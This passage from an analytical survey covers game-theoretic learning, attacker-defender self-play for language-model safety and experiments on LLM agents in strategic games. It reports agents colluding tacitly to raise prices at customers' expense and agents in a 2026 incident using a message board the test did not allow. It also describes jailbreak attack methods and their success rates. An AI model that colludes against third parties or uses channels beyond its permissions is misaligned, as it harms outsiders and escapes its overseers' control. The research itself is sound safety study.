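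Convergence from distant starting points is harder to guarantee. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves it for methods in which the players take turns, with one optimising fully against the other's current policy before the other takes a single step. If that step takes the second player's policy outside a permitted region, the method moves it back. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removes the need for this correction and lets either player go first. Neither result covers two agents that learn at the same time from an arbitrary start.

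Learning also can't cycle in potential games if the steps are small enough. Every agent that lowers its own cost lowers the shared potential Π by the same amount, so the group's learning is ordinary descent on Π. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves that learners in coordination games with an added smoothing term converge to the smoothed game's only equilibrium, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. But Hosseinirad and colleagues showed that in linear-quadratic potential games among agents that respond only to their own state, the point where policy gradient settles need not be a Nash equilibrium.

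Outside these two classes, most positive results are local or need extra conditions. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies stochastic games in which the agents estimate their slopes from play. It proves that learners who start near an equilibrium will reach it with high probability if it passes a test similar to the one for a minimum in ordinary optimisation. If the equilibrium policies also involve no randomness, the learners reach it in a finite number of updates.

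*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) notes that natural policy gradient provably converges in general-sum linear-quadratic games when the horizon is finite and the dynamics are noisy, but may fail to converge without noise. The paper's own method converged faster and more reliably than policy gradients on 1,000 random systems, which is good evidence that it often works but not a proof that it always does.

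Learning rules with memory, which also use recent trends, help only partly. Suppose three players each choose one of two options. Player 1 wins by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. They can't all win, and the only equilibrium is for each to toss a fair coin. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any linear rule of this type, learners move away from the equilibrium in some version of the game. The versions differ only in the scale of player 1's payoffs, which doesn't affect anyone's preferences. A follow-up, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), shows that suitable rules with memory can stabilise some equilibria with random choices that simpler rules don't stabilise. A designer who knows the game may therefore find a rule that works for it,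 but can't rely on one such rule for every game.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that no learning rule of a broad kind can lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Economists have long defended the equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it, which these rules cannot guarantee. The theorem covers finite games without a changing state, and rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the players' current strategies fully determine how those strategies change next.

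The theorem also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which requires the *chain recurrent* points to be exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if the players could return to it with arbitrarily small nudges, and every learning process ends up among such points. Milionis and colleagues give a two-player game with three actions per player for which no rule meets this requirement. Under any rule, some players will cycle, settle on something that isn't an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

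No learning rule can lead agents to equilibrium from every starting point in this game, because the equilibria form a closed loop and the space of all strategies has no hole in it. Such a rule would have to shrink the whole space continuously onto the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing.

The loop exists only because certain payoffs in the game are exactly equal. Game theorists call such games *degenerate*, and almost every small change to the payoffs leaves a finite number of separate equilibria instead. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by moving the players straight towards one equilibrium picked in advance. Someone has to compute that equilibrium first, so the rule hardly counts as learning.

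They also proved a version for approximate equilibria that doesn't depend on exact ties. It holds for a region of games around the original one, with a tolerance of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. But the condition is again strict, because the chain recurrent points must be exactly the set of *all* approximate equilibria. A rule that led everyone to just one of them would fail the condition but still be useful. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules, at least one of which is known to reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

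Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle to learning an equilibrium is computation. They studied learning rules in which players can compute each step quickly, even if reaching the equilibrium takes an enormous number of steps. No known rule of this kind converges in every game. They conjecture that if one existed, computing an equilibrium would also be easy (P would equal PPAD), which most computer scientists doubt.

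They proved consequences of this sort for two families of rules, one of which moves directly toward a chosen equilibrium. They also covered rules with an easily computed measure of progress. The general conjecture remains open, and they showed that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

A particular group of AI agents may still converge. But no general result guarantees it, so a designer who relies on convergence has to show it for the specific game and learning rule.

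### Safety while the agents are learning

Proofs of convergence usually assume that the agents start out safe. Suppose both agents on the shared service begin with a gain of 0.268. The deviation grows without limit and both costs are infinite. A small change by either agent leaves them infinite, so neither has a slope to follow and gradient play can't begin. The agents could measure costs over a limited time instead, but they would be learning on a service that is already failing.

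Each update also has to keep the system stable. When an agent controls a linear system alone and every deviation adds to its loss, the loss rises towards infinity as the agent approaches an unstable policy, which serves as a warning. Bu and colleagues point out that a zero-sum game may give no such warning. Suppose the deviation follows dx/dt = x + u + w, and the agent's loss per unit of time is x² + u² − 2w². The agent chooses u to make the loss small, and the adversary chooses w to make it large. If the agent plays u = −x and the adversary plays w = x, the loss is x² + x² − 2x² = 0 at every moment. The deviation still grows as fast as if neither had acted, so an agent that monitored only its loss would not detect the instability.

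The adversary may even want the system's state to grow without bound, since that can raise the agent's cost. Bu and colleagues therefore restrict both players to policies that could keep the system stable when paired with a suitable policy from the other player, and their algorithms keep the system stable under the two policies throughout. This restriction is reasonable for an adversary that exists only inside a training program, but a designer can't impose it on another company's agent.

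Even when learning is stable, agents can be less safe while they learn than after they have settled. With the random shocks used earlier, two agents that begin with gains of 1.25 leave the load beyond the breakdown level of 2 for 4.6% of the time. The share falls to about 0.3% as they approach the equal split, and to 0.006% once they have separated. A designer who reported only the final figure would leave out nearly all the breakdowns. These breakdowns do little harm if the agents can learn in a simulator, but agents that keep learning after deployment make their mistakes on the real service.

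### Self-play between attacker and defender models

One safety method for language models relies on an equilibrium. In a November talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) described training an attacker and a defender against each other. She said that if the game converges to the Nash equilibrium, the defender is fully safe against any prompt the attacker can find. She also reported that harmful outputs fell by up to 95%.

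*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender. The defender answers, and a separate judge model scores the result. The defender loses points for a harmful answer and for refusing a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything.

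The proof of the guarantee assumes that harmful answers score −1, safe answers score at least 0, and the defender can always refuse safely. If the equilibrium defender gave a harmful answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by always refusing, so its policy wouldn't be an equilibrium policy.

This is correct for a defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models choose their answers partly at random. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt well 90% of the time and harmfully 10% of the time, scoring 1 for each good answer and −1 for each harmful one, for an average of 0.8. If the attacker can limit the defender's average to 0 with other prompts, it never sends this one, so the harmful answers don't lower the defender's score. The two can therefore be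 in a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would fail on that prompt 10% of the time.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap with a stricter solution, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer is then safe, provided a safe refusal is always available. They acknowledge that finding this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models. They train the attacker and defender in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other. But the defender is trained only on prompts the attacker produces, so the training doesn't ensure that it answers all other prompts well.

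Both theorems also define safety by the judge's score, so an answer that the judge wrongly accepts counts as safe. The penalty for harm must also be larger than the penalty for a wrong refusal. Otherwise, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless would score 0 or more and count as safe.

Liu and colleagues say their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Their training runs stopped after 200 steps. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against three models before and after training.

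| Model | Fixed set of adversarial prompts | PAIR (refines one prompt) | X-Teaming (several turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 76% → 66% |

The training clearly helped, with little increase in wrongly refused requests. But the trained models are still far from safe against every possible prompt. The reductions of around 95% in harmful answers were mostly on plain harmful requests, which safety-trained models usually refused anyway. On one such test, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The average reduction across 11 safety benchmarks was 36%.

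During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers to the attacker in the same run levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the training was heading towards the safe equilibrium. X-Teaming, an attack system that plans over several turns, still succeeded against the 14B model two-thirds of the time. A defender that resists the attacker it trained with has passed a much easier test than the one in the theorem, which covers every possible prompt.

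### Bounds fitted to past behaviour

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues trained some defenders on a fixed collection of earlier attack prompts instead of through self-play. These defenders soon scored almost perfectly on that collection but did poorly against new attacks. The 14B version gave harmful answers to 50.5% of a separate set of adversarial prompts, compared with 37.2% for the version trained through self-play. Both versions had the same additional training on ordinary conversations.

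Statistical bounds, such as the earlier one from 688 clean runs, have the same weakness, because an opponent that learns won't keep behaving as it did in those runs.

A safety bound based on an opponent's past behaviour can fail even if the opponent isn't hostile. Suppose agent 2 on the shared service has never used a gain below 1.4. Agent 1 treats this as a bound and picks the best gain against 1.4, which is 1.766. It calculates that the load will spend at most 0.23% of the time beyond the breakdown level. But agent 2 is also learning, and its best reply to 1.766 is only 1.261. With that reply, the actual share is 0.42%, nearly twice the calculated limit. The bound was correct for agent 2's past gains, but it failed because agent 1 relied on it and so changed agent 2's best reply. If agent 1 lowers the bound to 1.261 and recalculates, the new bound fails for the same reason. Agent 2's best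 reply falls to 1.018, and the pair moves step by step towards the unequal equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues call the underlying difficulty *non-stationarity*. When several agents learn at once, the problem each one faces keeps changing, so the guarantees of methods designed for a single learner no longer hold. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), each agent estimates how the state responds to its own actions and leaves the other agent's actions out of its model. In an example with two equilibria, some runs ended at one, some ended at the other, and in some the agents kept oscillating.

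In dynamic game terms, these agents have left the other agent's policy and learning rule out of the state, and an outsider can seldom observe either. A limit that the other agent can't exceed, such as a spending cap in the payment system, still holds however much that agent learns. Without such a limit, the designer has to repeat the safety check whenever the other agent may have changed, and an agent that learns continuously may have changed again before the check ends.

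## Do language-model agents behave like the players in these models?

The learners in the last section adjusted a few numbers by a known rule. A language-model agent instead reads a description of its situation and writes an answer, so only experiments can show whether game theory predicts its behavior.

A game model assumes that each player has a stable objective, knows which actions are available, and bases its choices on the modelled state. A Nash equilibrium also assumes that the players choose separately, so that one can change its policy while the others keep theirs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 raise doubts about all of these assumptions. Most of these experiments use fixed games, which the language models play once or repeat with the same payoffs, so they are weaker evidence about games in which the state changes.

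### Whether the objective is stable

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the choices of a player that maximises its expected payoff, just as doubling an agent's costs did not change its preferences on the shared service. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models behave this way in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and 40 games in each setting.

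Cooperation varied with the size of the payoffs and with the language, which sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. The paper's labels for cooperating and defecting don't match its payoff table, so the direction of these changes is uncertain. But players with a stable objective should not have changed their behavior in either direction.

In a much larger test, *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 one-shot scenarios, each based on one of six simple two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Fifteen models each played against themselves and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases.

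| Game | What makes it hard | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the other does | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but prefer different options | 47% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays most, but only if the other cooperates too | 57% |
| Chicken | Each wants to hold firm, but it is disastrous if both do | 77% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
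| No conflict | Nothing | 100% |

Players who maximise their own payoff would never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the models did better there than theory predicts. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but the models failed to reach it 43% of the time. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

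In the main test, the researchers gave the models a story without numerical payoffs. When they added the payoffs, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they gave the models only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action in about 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. A designer who computed the equilibrium from the payoffs would have predicted the models' choices well in the payoffs-only game but badly in the more realistic story version.

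Instructions can change behaviour just as much. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running Gemini Pro bid for network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If two agents bid x₁ and x₂ and each values the whole capacity at 2, agent 1's payoff is 2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. At equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and has a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity, and its payoff rises to 0.9.

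Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their actions only slowly, and the result depended on their partly random first move. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, their play became unstable.

In a fourth prompt, Yao and colleagues told the agent that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and instructed it to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents then cooperated, and three runs of ten rounds ended near the best joint outcome. The paper concludes that agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity, but this test shows only that they can carry out a cooperative strategy described in the prompt.

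### Whether the agent knows its actions

In these experiments, the prompt lists the available actions, so the second assumption holds almost by design. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) reports that its small models failed to name a valid action in 3 to 9% of rounds. The way the prompt presents the actions also affects which one models choose. Cobben and colleagues found that models picked the same option in 85% of coordination scenarios with explicit payoffs, but 10.5 points less often when the options appeared in random order, because some of the earlier success came from choosing whichever option was first.

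Neither agents with access to real software nor their designers have a complete list of the actions the agents can take. In the July 2026 incident, for example, the agents communicated through a message board that the test was not supposed to allow. A worst-case guarantee that covers only the expected actions would not have covered their use of the message board.

### Whether choices depend on the state

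Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models react to what happens during a game, as a feedback player would. Groups of four Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token a player put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Contributing therefore benefited the group, but the contributor lost 0.6 tokens for each token contributed. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, settings and prompt wording, with 24 groups in each.

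People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less in later rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. They did not fall in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out, although they were higher in games without a fixed end. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of cooperation for a type of game and keep to it. An agent that did this on the shared service would push equally hard whatever the deviation was, and the service would fail.

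Teo's paper is a working draft about an older family of models, and other models do react when a game has a known end. The paper cites a benchmark of 25 models that began defecting in the last round of such games. Gemini Pro also stopped cooperating towards the end of Yao and colleagues' second game, in which firms choose how much to produce.

However, Gemini Pro's behaviour also changed with information that should not matter. In both of Yao and colleagues' games, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and the total of the others' actions. Yet when groups of agents saw only the total, they acted erratically and stopped cooperating. The researchers attribute this to a concern with fairness, which agents can judge only by comparing themselves with other individuals. A mean field game assumes that agents need to know only the aggregate, so this small test is a reason to check that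 assumption before applying such a model to language-model agents.

### Copies of one model

Copies of one model are unlikely to choose independently. If two copies receive the same information, the reasoning that leads one to change its policy will usually lead the other to change too.

This can improve safety. On the shared service with a = 2, the equal split has gains of 1.549 because each agent treats the other's gain as fixed. Two copies that know they will choose alike need to compare only equal pairs of gains. The best pair is 2.414 each, which is also the joint optimum. Each agent's cost falls from 1.55 to 1.21, and the time beyond the breakdown level falls from 0.3% to about 0.0002%. (These figures are again plain arithmetic.)

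But copies also make the same mistakes. If a faulty update halves one agent's gain at the equal split, the deviation still shrinks at rate 0.32, but if it halves both gains, the deviation grows at rate 0.45. If each copy reasons that the other will use the larger gain, both use 0.268, which is the worst of the mismatches described earlier.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in about 53,000 one-shot games between copies of the same model. They told each model that the other players were running the same model, and the copies did not communicate. The score is 1 for the best possible joint outcome, −1 for the worst, and 0 for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff.

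In two-player games, the two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above zero in nearly all cases, and Gemini reached 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. But the baseline is low. In the paper's opening example, two copies of a model both choose A and get 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each at the equilibrium in which they randomize. Both choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, so the copies reached a better equilibrium but did not outperform equilibrium play.

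Most of the eleven smaller open models did well when the copies had to match and poorly when they had to differ. Three of them scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices. If each copy independently chooses A with probability 0.9, they differ only 18% of the time, whereas two coin tosses would differ half the time. Identical policies cannot beat coin tosses in a two-option game of this kind, yet GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that reward differing. It must have used some difference between the copies, probably their roles as Player 1 and Player 2.

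Designers can supply such a difference on purpose, by giving each copy a number and a rule about who goes first. The private mediator suggested earlier for competing robots also supplies one. When Cobben and colleagues described such a mediator in the prompts of six models, the rate of best joint outcomes rose from 62% to 93%. Ordinary messages were less reliable. In Chicken, they raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and binding contracts raised it to 38%, because a model that expected the other to swerve often went straight, and both copies could reason this way at once.

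Larger groups had more trouble. When the smaller models played in two teams with three possible actions, most scored below zero in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the hosted models in team games because of the cost. Cobben and colleagues found that pairing different models didn't help either, with best joint outcomes 6 points less common than when each model played itself.

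### The strongest case for equilibrium

Despite these results, Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that ordinary language-model agents can reach an equilibrium without special training. The proof concerns an infinitely repeated game in which everyone sees all past actions, and it has these main conditions:

- **The game:** the payoffs are the same in every round, and the game is not one of a class in which learning and optimising conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors.
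- **Beliefs:** each agent updates its beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule and never rules out anything that can actually happen.
- **Choices:** each agent's plan eventually becomes nearly optimal given its beliefs, at least in the situations that actually arise.

Kang proves that under these conditions, for any ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which play stays within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem in the last section, because that theorem covers learning rules without memory, while Kang's agents remember everything that has happened.

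A language model chooses partly at random, so it doesn't always choose the best reply to its beliefs. Kang models this as an agent that draws one guess about its opponent's strategy at random, according to its beliefs, and plans the best reply to that guess. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two such draws would differ, which approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of its opponent's strategy. If the agent gives one strategy a 90% chance and another 10%, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

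For this kind of agent, Kang's proof requires a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's real one. If the opponent is also learning, the list has to include its whole rule for learning and responding. Nobody can check this for another company's agent. The rule must also stay fixed throughout the game, so replacing the model behind an agent partway through breaks the assumption.

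Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games. Each setting had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. The table shows how often play matched the target in rounds 190 to 200.

| Target | Direct answer | Predict the next move, then act | Infer a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
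| The same pattern, with unknown payoffs | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row is an easy test, because mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as success. The last column is impressive, but the model had help from a program. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a short list, and the program simulated possible replies and chose the best one. The prompt also told the agents to expect the cooperative pattern. The experiment shows that a model inside this program can sustain cooperation, not that independently built agents will do so by themselves.

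The theorem does not cover games with a changing state. Kang treats repeated games as a baseline to work out before richer models such as Markov perfect equilibrium, in which policies depend on the current state. The proof assumes the same payoffs in every round, though parts of the argument might carry over to changing states because the results on Bayesian prediction apply to many kinds of process. The proof also guarantees nothing about what happens before play settles. In the worst mismatch on the shared service, the breakdown came after about 2 units of time, so an agent that acts ten times per unit would have only 20 rounds to learn what the other is doing.

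### Equilibria that harm others

Reaching an equilibrium can also be the problem. In Yao and colleagues' second game, two firms choose how much to produce. A firm that produces x earns x(15 − X), where X is the total output, as if it had no costs and sold at a price of 15 − X. At the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25.

Two Gemini Pro agents each started with an output of 5. Agent 1 cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, agent 2 followed, and by round 5 each produced 3.75 and earned 28.1. The price rose from 5 to 7.5, so customers would pay 50% more per unit and get 25% fewer units. When the researchers made one agent raise its output, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once the first had cut its output again.

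This is *tacit collusion*, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it breaks the pattern. It can be a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. A firm that breaks the pattern earns at most 31.6 for one round. If the other firm then goes back to producing 5 for good, the first can earn at most 25 in each later round. Breaking the pattern is therefore unprofitable if the chance of another round is always above 53%.

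Similarly, one of Kang's cooperative targets has two shops take turns running promotions. If they played only once, both would run one. In the repeated game, a shop that breaks the pattern faces two rounds of price war. The planning agents followed the pattern in 100% of the measured rounds. Kang counts that as a success, but customers see half as many promotions. Kang also cites a study of German petrol stations that linked pricing algorithms to higher margins in concentrated markets, so the concern goes beyond laboratory games.

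So an outcome can be stable and good for every player while harming people outside the game. GT-HarmBench would not detect that harm because it adds up only the two players' payoffs.

### Training for strategic safety

Arumugam and colleagues try to train such behaviour out of language models. Their method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), maximises

J = u − λₑ e − λ_c c − λₓ x

where u is the agent's payoff, e is the extra payoff that hostile opponents earn against it, c is how often it joins a colluding partner, and x is the cost to others. The weights λ differ from game to game. The researchers first fine-tuned two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, on about 32,000 example games and then applied SEPO. The table shows e for most of their tests, with 20 games per opponent.

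| Game and model | Original | After examples | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Simpler negotiation, Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Simplified poker, Gemma | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simplified poker, Qwen | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00, then 0.85 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Qwen | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |

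(The table leaves out Gemma's prisoner's dilemma results because the paper's text and table give different figures.) SEPO usually made the models harder to exploit than they were after the examples. But when training continued past its best point, Qwen played poker worse than the original model. A score of zero applies only to a fixed pool of opponents.

It is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training method plays each game several times and reinforces choices that score above the group's average. If two attempts earn 3 and 1, they are 1 above and 1 below the average. Subtracting the same penalty from both leaves these differences unchanged, so the penalty has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they compute e separately for each attempt. But their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all attempts, which would cancel out. Their main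 comparisons don't include a model that they trained on payoff alone, which could have settled the question.

### What changes when actions have lasting effects

All the experiments in this section use fixed games. The table compares them with two from earlier sections in which the state changes.

| Experiment | Form | What earlier actions change |
|---|---|---|
| Cobben and colleagues | One-shot | Nothing |
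| Sinishaw and colleagues | One-shot | Nothing |
| Huynh and colleagues | Repeated, fixed payoffs | Only the history |
| Teo | Repeated, fixed payoffs | Only the history |
| Yao and colleagues | Repeated, fixed payoffs | Only the history |
| Kang | Repeated, fixed payoffs | Only the history |
| Arumugam and colleagues | Short fixed games | Only the history |
| GovSim | Changing state | The fish, grass or pollution that remains |
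| ReGuard's driving tests | Changing state | The car's position |

The one-shot and repeated games are good evidence about whether prompts, labels or copies affect an agent's choices, since those effects probably persist when a state is added. But these games have no failure set, so they are poor evidence about whether a group would stay out of one.

A strategy that works well in a repeated game can be dangerous in a dynamic one. Retaliation gave the Gemini agents one bad round but helped them return to cooperation. Suppose two agents on the shared service are at the equal split with a = 2, the deviation is 0.5, and agent 2 stops correcting. If agent 1 keeps its gain of 1.549, the deviation takes 3.1 units of time to reach the breakdown level, which may be long enough for agent 2 to recover. If agent 1 retaliates by stopping too, the service breaks down after 0.69 units.
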